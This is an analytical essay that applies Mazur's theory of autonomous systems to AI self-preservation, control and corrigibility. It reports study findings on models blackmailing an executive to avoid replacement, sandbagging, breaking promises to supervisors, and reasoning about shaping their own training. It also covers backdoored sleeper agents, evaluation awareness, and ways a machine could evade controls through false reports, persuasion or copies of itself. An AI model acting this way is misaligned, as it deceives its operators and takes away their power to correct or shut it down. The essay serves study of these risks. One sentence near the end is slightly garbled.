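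The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list more directly in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft about an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. Gallow treated those desires as random and used decision theory to work out which choices they would tend to favour. He found that Sia would tend to leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and keep more choices open for later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on the list, including self-preservation. If Sia's desires are random, she may care as much about what happens after she is gone as about anything she could do herself.

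Gallow's result weakens the claim that self-preservation follows from almost any goal. It applies less to the machines people actually build, because people give them work to do rather than random desires, and most work stops when the machine is switched off. A coffee robot is therefore more likely than Sia to have a reason to stay on. But developers can also train a machine to accept being switched off, and neither Gallow's analysis of random desires nor Turner's analysis of shuffled rewards covers this.

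### Evidence from AI models

Some of the most relevant evidence concerns goals rather than survival. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its answers might affect later training. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a bad action taken now could become a habit in future versions. The researchers noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI. They had not tried to elicit it, and the test scenarios did not mention training. They did not say how often it occurred beyond "occasionally".

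GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that it even described resisting shutdown as a pattern that training must not reinforce. This is hard to reconcile with Mazur's theory, in which an autonomous system protects its own ability to steer. It fits Bostrom's view better, since he expected agents to value the survival of their goals above their own survival. A model that accepts shutdown to keep a bad habit out of its successors would be an unusually pure example of that preference.

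Anthropic found a comparable episode in the training of the model that underlies both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which have different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model met a question whose official answer it believed to be wrong. It reasoned that giving its honest answer would earn a lower score, and that training might then make it less honest. It appeared to dismiss this thought, but gave the official answer anyway. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the account in the system card, Anthropic's published safety report on the model. Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned and saw no wider pattern of self-preservation, but it built a test of whether models guard their goals against training.

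A single episode can't show how often this behavior occurs, and this one has a simpler explanation. The model gave the answer that would score best, and its talk of protecting its honesty may have been an excuse. Højmark and Newman suspect something similar of GLM-5.3. Their best guess is that its reasoning grew out of earlier attempts to work out what would earn a reward. OpenAI has described reasoning of this kind in its own models too. In some scenarios it was so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether a model thought it was in training.

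An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows how strongly a grader can influence a model. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes the design. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy came to believe that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other came to believe that the leaders valued finishing the task but the grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish its task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

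This supports the fourth premise of the instrumental argument, that models choose means to an end, but not the first. If a model's goal is a high score on the present task, that goal ends with the task, so existing next week would do little to further it.

A long-term goal can give a machine a reason to protect its capabilities. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (Apollo Research, 2025) reported that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities it needed for such a goal, though it behaved deceptively less often than o3. The wording of the goal in its instructions had a significant effect, as one would expect if the goal supplied the reason. Mazur's account instead suggests that a system would guard its abilities whatever its task.

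*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, provides the clearest evidence for something other than instrumental reasoning. The study gave 16 models the job of handling email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models still attempted blackmail when the replacement would pursue the same goal. In the switch example, a reliable successor removed the machine's reason to resist. A model that resists anyway looks more like a system defending itself, although its resistance may also reflect uncertainty about whether its successor will do the job as well.

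Another possible explanation, which neither Mazur nor Omohundro offered, is that language models imitate the human writing they learn from, which includes stories about people who fear death and computers that refuse to be switched off. Given a scene like Lynch's, with a threatened machine, a guilty executive and a deadline, a model may continue the story the way such stories usually go. GLM-5.3's remarks about shutdown also point to human writing as the source. N8 Programs reports that the model justified them with "P(Doom) reasoning", a phrase from debates about whether AI will destroy humanity, which it could hardly have arrived at by calculating how to finish a task.

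A blackmail message does the same damage even if the model is imitating stories, but imitation would change what researchers should expect. If a model is imitating stories, its behaviour should change with the setting and characters even when the stakes stay the same. If it is reasoning about means, its behaviour should change with the probabilities and downsides, as in the switch example. A system with its own interest in Mazur's sense should keep protecting itself when both the story and the task change. The studies above mostly varied one of these factors at a time, and several varied none.

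Models that recognise a test make such comparisons harder. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness shifts the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might hide an inclination to protect itself, or act out the dramatic role it thinks the testers have written for it.

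## Whether a system with its own interest can be controlled

Mazur's definitions are general enough to include machines, but neither Bielecki's summary nor Jolanta Wilsz's account of the theory contains a warning from him about artificial autonomous systems. Węgrzyn presents the autonomous system as a model of how living things work, and Wilsz applies it to pupils and teachers. Applying their ideas about control to machines is therefore an inference, and it holds only for a machine with its own interest, unlike the vehicle sent on a one-way trip.

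### A conflict of interests

Wilsz (2016), in *Funkcjonowanie ucznia w procesie edukacyjnym ze względu na jego homeostatyczny mechanizm regulacji*, considers an autonomous system whose outside organiser is also autonomous. The organiser has its own interests, and one should expect it to pursue them at the expense of others. If its interests are incompatible with those of the system it steers, the two are in conflict, whether or not the conflict is visible. The steered system's homeostat then lets it "block" influences that would make it act against its own interest.

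AI companies have interests of their own, but these need not conflict with a machine's. A cart horse and its owner both do better when the horse is fed and rested. Similarly, a machine that needed electricity and a company that sold the machine's work could both benefit for as long as the work was profitable. Their interests would conflict once the company could save money by replacing the machine, because replacement would end the machine's ability to steer itself.

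Wilsz remarks that a conflict may not be visible, which matters more for machines than for pupils. A machine may obey an order because nothing in it conflicts with the order, or because it cannot yet refuse. Operators cannot tell which just by watching it work.

The homeostat's power to block an influence also has limits. Wilsz writes that some people respond to a disturbance by changing their surroundings, while a large disturbance "paralyses" others. A system whose interest gives it a reason to resist may still lack the means. A machine that runs on one power cable within its operator's reach is easy to switch off, however strong its interest in staying on. It would be much harder to stop if it had copies in several data centres and paid for its own computing.

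Wilsz concludes that school rules that suit pupils are unnecessary, because pupils would do those things anyway, and that schools should change the rules that don't suit pupils. The first conclusion goes too far, because drivers who all want to get home safely still need a rule about which side of the road to use. Similarly, a machine whose interests didn't conflict with people's would still need people to tell it what they wanted.

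### Four channels of coercion

An organiser who can't get agreement may turn to coercion. In a passage that the commentator Pawlak quotes, Mazur listed four channels for it: information going in, information coming out, energy going in and activity coming out. The organiser can restrict or force the flow through each channel, which makes eight forms of coercion. A jailer, for example, can withhold a prisoner's food or feed a hunger striker by force.

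The table extends Mazur's list to an AI system. The examples are not his.

| Channel | Restricting it | Forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Information in | No internet access | Instructions it cannot skip |
| Information out | A filter that blocks some answers | Compulsory reports on its actions |
| Energy in | Less computing power, or none | Keeping it running when it would otherwise stop |
| Activity out | No permission to send email or run code | Tasks it cannot decline |

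Restricting a channel is usually more reliable than forcing it. An operator can cut off internet access without the machine's cooperation. But a compulsory report passes through the machine's correlator, so the machine can submit a false one. It can also do a compulsory task badly on purpose, as GPT-5 sometimes did in Apollo Research's tests. Forcing a channel therefore works only to the extent that the operator can check the result.

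Restrictions also make a machine less useful, and a machine that receives nothing and does nothing is useless. Operators therefore have to leave some channels open, and an open channel can help the machine reopen a closed one. For example, a machine that can only exchange text with its operator might persuade the operator to give it internet access. Cutting off energy is the most decisive restriction, because steering uses power, but operators have to cut it off from every running copy.

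All four channels cross the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and none reaches the correlator or the homeostat directly. This makes sense for people, whom others mostly influence from outside, but AI developers can also change a model's internals.

### Rigid character and trainable machines

Mazur considered a person's character rigid, so he thought nobody could change it from outside. It can still change from within, as dynamism does with age. He advised changing the situation instead of the character.

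Wilsz applies this advice to the classroom. She would give pupils who like to perform chances to show off what they know. Pupils who depend on order would get firm rules and precise explanations, and those who like to direct others would get something to organise and some sense of power. She also quotes Mazur's complaint that schools want all pupils to be equally diligent and obedient, as alike as the slats of a park fence.

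Training changes an AI model's dispositions by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers on which its behaviour depends. Developers can train one copy of a network to refuse a request and another copy to carry it out. If character means whatever governs a system's steering, a model's character is not rigid in Mazur's sense.

But training does not always change the disposition that developers want to change. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. One method, which provoked bad behaviour and penalised it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. Because the researchers had created the disposition by training, it was alterable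 in principle, but it would have been close to rigid for a developer who did not know about the trigger.

A model might also act to protect its dispositions if it could foresee its training, as GLM-5.3's reasoning suggested. Mazur's alternative is to leave the machine as it is and arrange its situation so that cooperating serves its interest. This works in a school partly because a domineering pupil put in charge of a class project has no power outside it. Operators who gave a power-seeking machine more power to keep it cooperative would gradually lose the ability to arrange its situation.

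### Corrigibility

A corrigible AI system lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resistance. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues set out what this would involve. The system should tolerate correction and preferably help with it, and it should not deceive or manipulate its operators. It should repair safety measures such as an off switch when they break, or at least report the fault. It should also ensure that any new systems it builds are corrigible.

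A corrigible machine is far from Mazur's autonomous system, because it has to maintain and repair the device that lets somebody else end its steering.

It is difficult to give a machine a reason to allow its own shutdown without also giving it a reason to cause one. Suppose a machine runs a factory and values a normal day's work at 10. If it values a shutdown at 0, it has a reason to disable its off switch. If its designers raise the value of a shutdown to 20, it has a reason to press the switch itself or frighten someone into pressing it.

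Soares and colleagues examined a method of making the two outcomes equal, called utility indifference. When the operators press the switch, the method credits the machine with whatever it would have expected from carrying on, so it gets 10 either way and gains nothing by interfering. But if maintaining the switch lowers its score by 0.1, the machine gets 9.9 with a working switch and 10 with a neglected one, so it lets the switch decay. It also has no reason to give its successors a switch. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

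A machine that counteracted every loss of its ability to steer could not be corrigible, because a shutdown is such a loss. But Mazur's definition does not clearly require an autonomous system to counteract every loss. A mouse that fails to notice an owl is still an autonomous system. A machine could protect itself against flat batteries, worn parts and thieves, and leave its operators' off switch alone. It would steer itself in its own interest until the operators intervened, and they could become its organisers whenever they chose.

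### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason for a machine to accept being switched off. They described a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. The person knows which it is, and will allow a good action but switch the robot off before a bad one.

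Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch off: 0

Let the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the decision to the person, because the person's choice contains information that the robot lacks. In general, if U is the value of the action to the person and E stands for an expected value:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting a well-informed person choose in each case, and the right side is the value of the best choice the robot can make without asking.

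The result depends on how well the person judges. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. With the same payoffs and a probability p that the action is good, the robot should defer rather than act when e < 1 − p. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good will therefore override a person who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. If the robot is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting, even if the person is a perfect judge.

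That certainty may also be mistaken. A robot with a badly designed model of human wishes could assign a 95 per cent probability to a wrong conclusion, and its calculation would still favour ignoring the person. Deferring also stops being worthwhile if asking causes too much delay. In the original example, this happens when the delay reduces the value by more than 4. Wiener's worry about machines that work faster than people can follow applies here, because such a machine could reasonably predict that people's answers would be both late and bad.

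The calculation changes more fundamentally if the machine values only its own continuation, at 1 if it stays on and 0 if it does not. If it acts without asking, it stays on and gets 1. If it lets the person decide, it stays on only when the action is good, which has a probability of 0.6, so it expects 0.6. Even if the person is perfectly informed and answers immediately, the machine does better by not asking, because the person's information is about what benefits people, which this machine does not value.

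A machine could also value both. If it counts the benefit to the person as before and adds s for staying on, the choice is:

Act at once: 2 + s

Let the person decide: 6 + 0.6s

Deferring is better when s is below 10, the damage a bad action would do. The threshold stays at 10 whatever the probability of a good action, because the person switches the machine off only when the action is bad. The machine then loses s, and the person is spared a loss of 10. So a machine can have some interest in its own survival and still accept being switched off, if it gives enough weight to harm to people. Mazur's equations for an autonomous system contain no such weight, so a designer would have to add it.

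If a machine has only its own interest, operators can still follow Mazur's advice and change the situation. Suppose that when the machine acts without permission, they have a probability q of catching it and switching it off. Acting is now worth 1 − q, so deferring is better if q is above 0.4. The machine would obey as long as it expected to be caught that often, and it would gain by making itself harder to catch.

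### Whether designers should build such machines

Stacewicz (2003), in *Czy informatykom uda się skonstruować maszyny autonomiczne?*, contrasts two views of computers. In the first, computers are tools whose workings people can always change because people built them. The second treats them as a starting point for autonomous machines, which would act on their own account and could become people's partners or competitors. Stacewicz expected that such machines could be built. They would have general goals, such as using as little energy as possible, and would settle the details by learning and partly by chance.

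Stacewicz considered whether people could build these machines, not whether they should. But the learning he recommended makes it less certain that people can always change a machine they built. They can change something in it only if they know it is there, and the hidden behaviour in Hubinger's models remained after training by people with far more access to those models than an ordinary user has.

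A related Polish essay, *Czy powstaną maszyny autonomiczne?*, defines autonomous systems as those that can generate their own goals and shape their surroundings accordingly. A machine that invented the goal of composing a symphony but did nothing to stay switched on could meet this definition but not Mazur's. The essay suggests controlling inventive machines by having computer networks test their ideas much as society tests people's. A person's unpredictable idea spreads only if other people accept it and it does not threaten their safety. A similar test might work for machthe ideas of machines that need people's support, but it would not stop a machine that could carry out its idea alone.

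The philosopher Tomczyk (2025), in *Podmiotowość refleksyjna a autonomia sensomotoryczna w kontekście sprawczości sztucznych systemów poznawczych*, argues for building machines with a stake in their own survival. She draws on enactivism, which explains the mind through an organism's activity in its surroundings. A robot still exists when it is switched off, but a living thing has to keep acting to exist, and this is why some things matter to it. Tomczyk hopes that a machine that also had to act to exist would come to care about similar things to people, and so understand the intentions behind their requests.

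Tomczyk sets a demanding standard for such a machine. Programming it to value survival above all else would not be enough, because the norm would still come from the designer. The evolutionary algorithm EMOTIONAL had survival as its only goal and learned its own rules for dealing with its surroundings. She does not count it as a full agent, because its designers still decided where the system ended and its environment began. Mazur's theory has no clear rule for drawing that boundary.

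Tomczyk accepts that being similar to people would not make a machine safe, since people could destroy one another in a nuclear war. A machine that needed energy to survive might understand human needs better, but it might also compete with people to meet its own. Similarly, a fox understands why a farmer values hens, and it is a danger to them because it values them too. Tomczyk writes that switching off such a machine would be analogous to the death of an organism. The machine would then have a strong reason to resist, and its operators might have moral reasons to hesitate.

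A system also doesn't need an interest of its own to gain the practical advantages of self-maintenance. The space probe maintained itself only so that it could make its measurement.

Microsoft has taken the opposite approach to Tomczyk's. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

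The rule about failing at a task applies to machines with no interest of their own, such as Russell's coffee robot. The rule about shutdown applies both to that robot and to a machine that protects itself for its own sake. Writing these rules is much easier than giving a machine a lasting reason to follow them, as the neglected switch in the factory example shows. If Microsoft succeeded, its models could have all six of Mazur's organs and still have an outside organiser.
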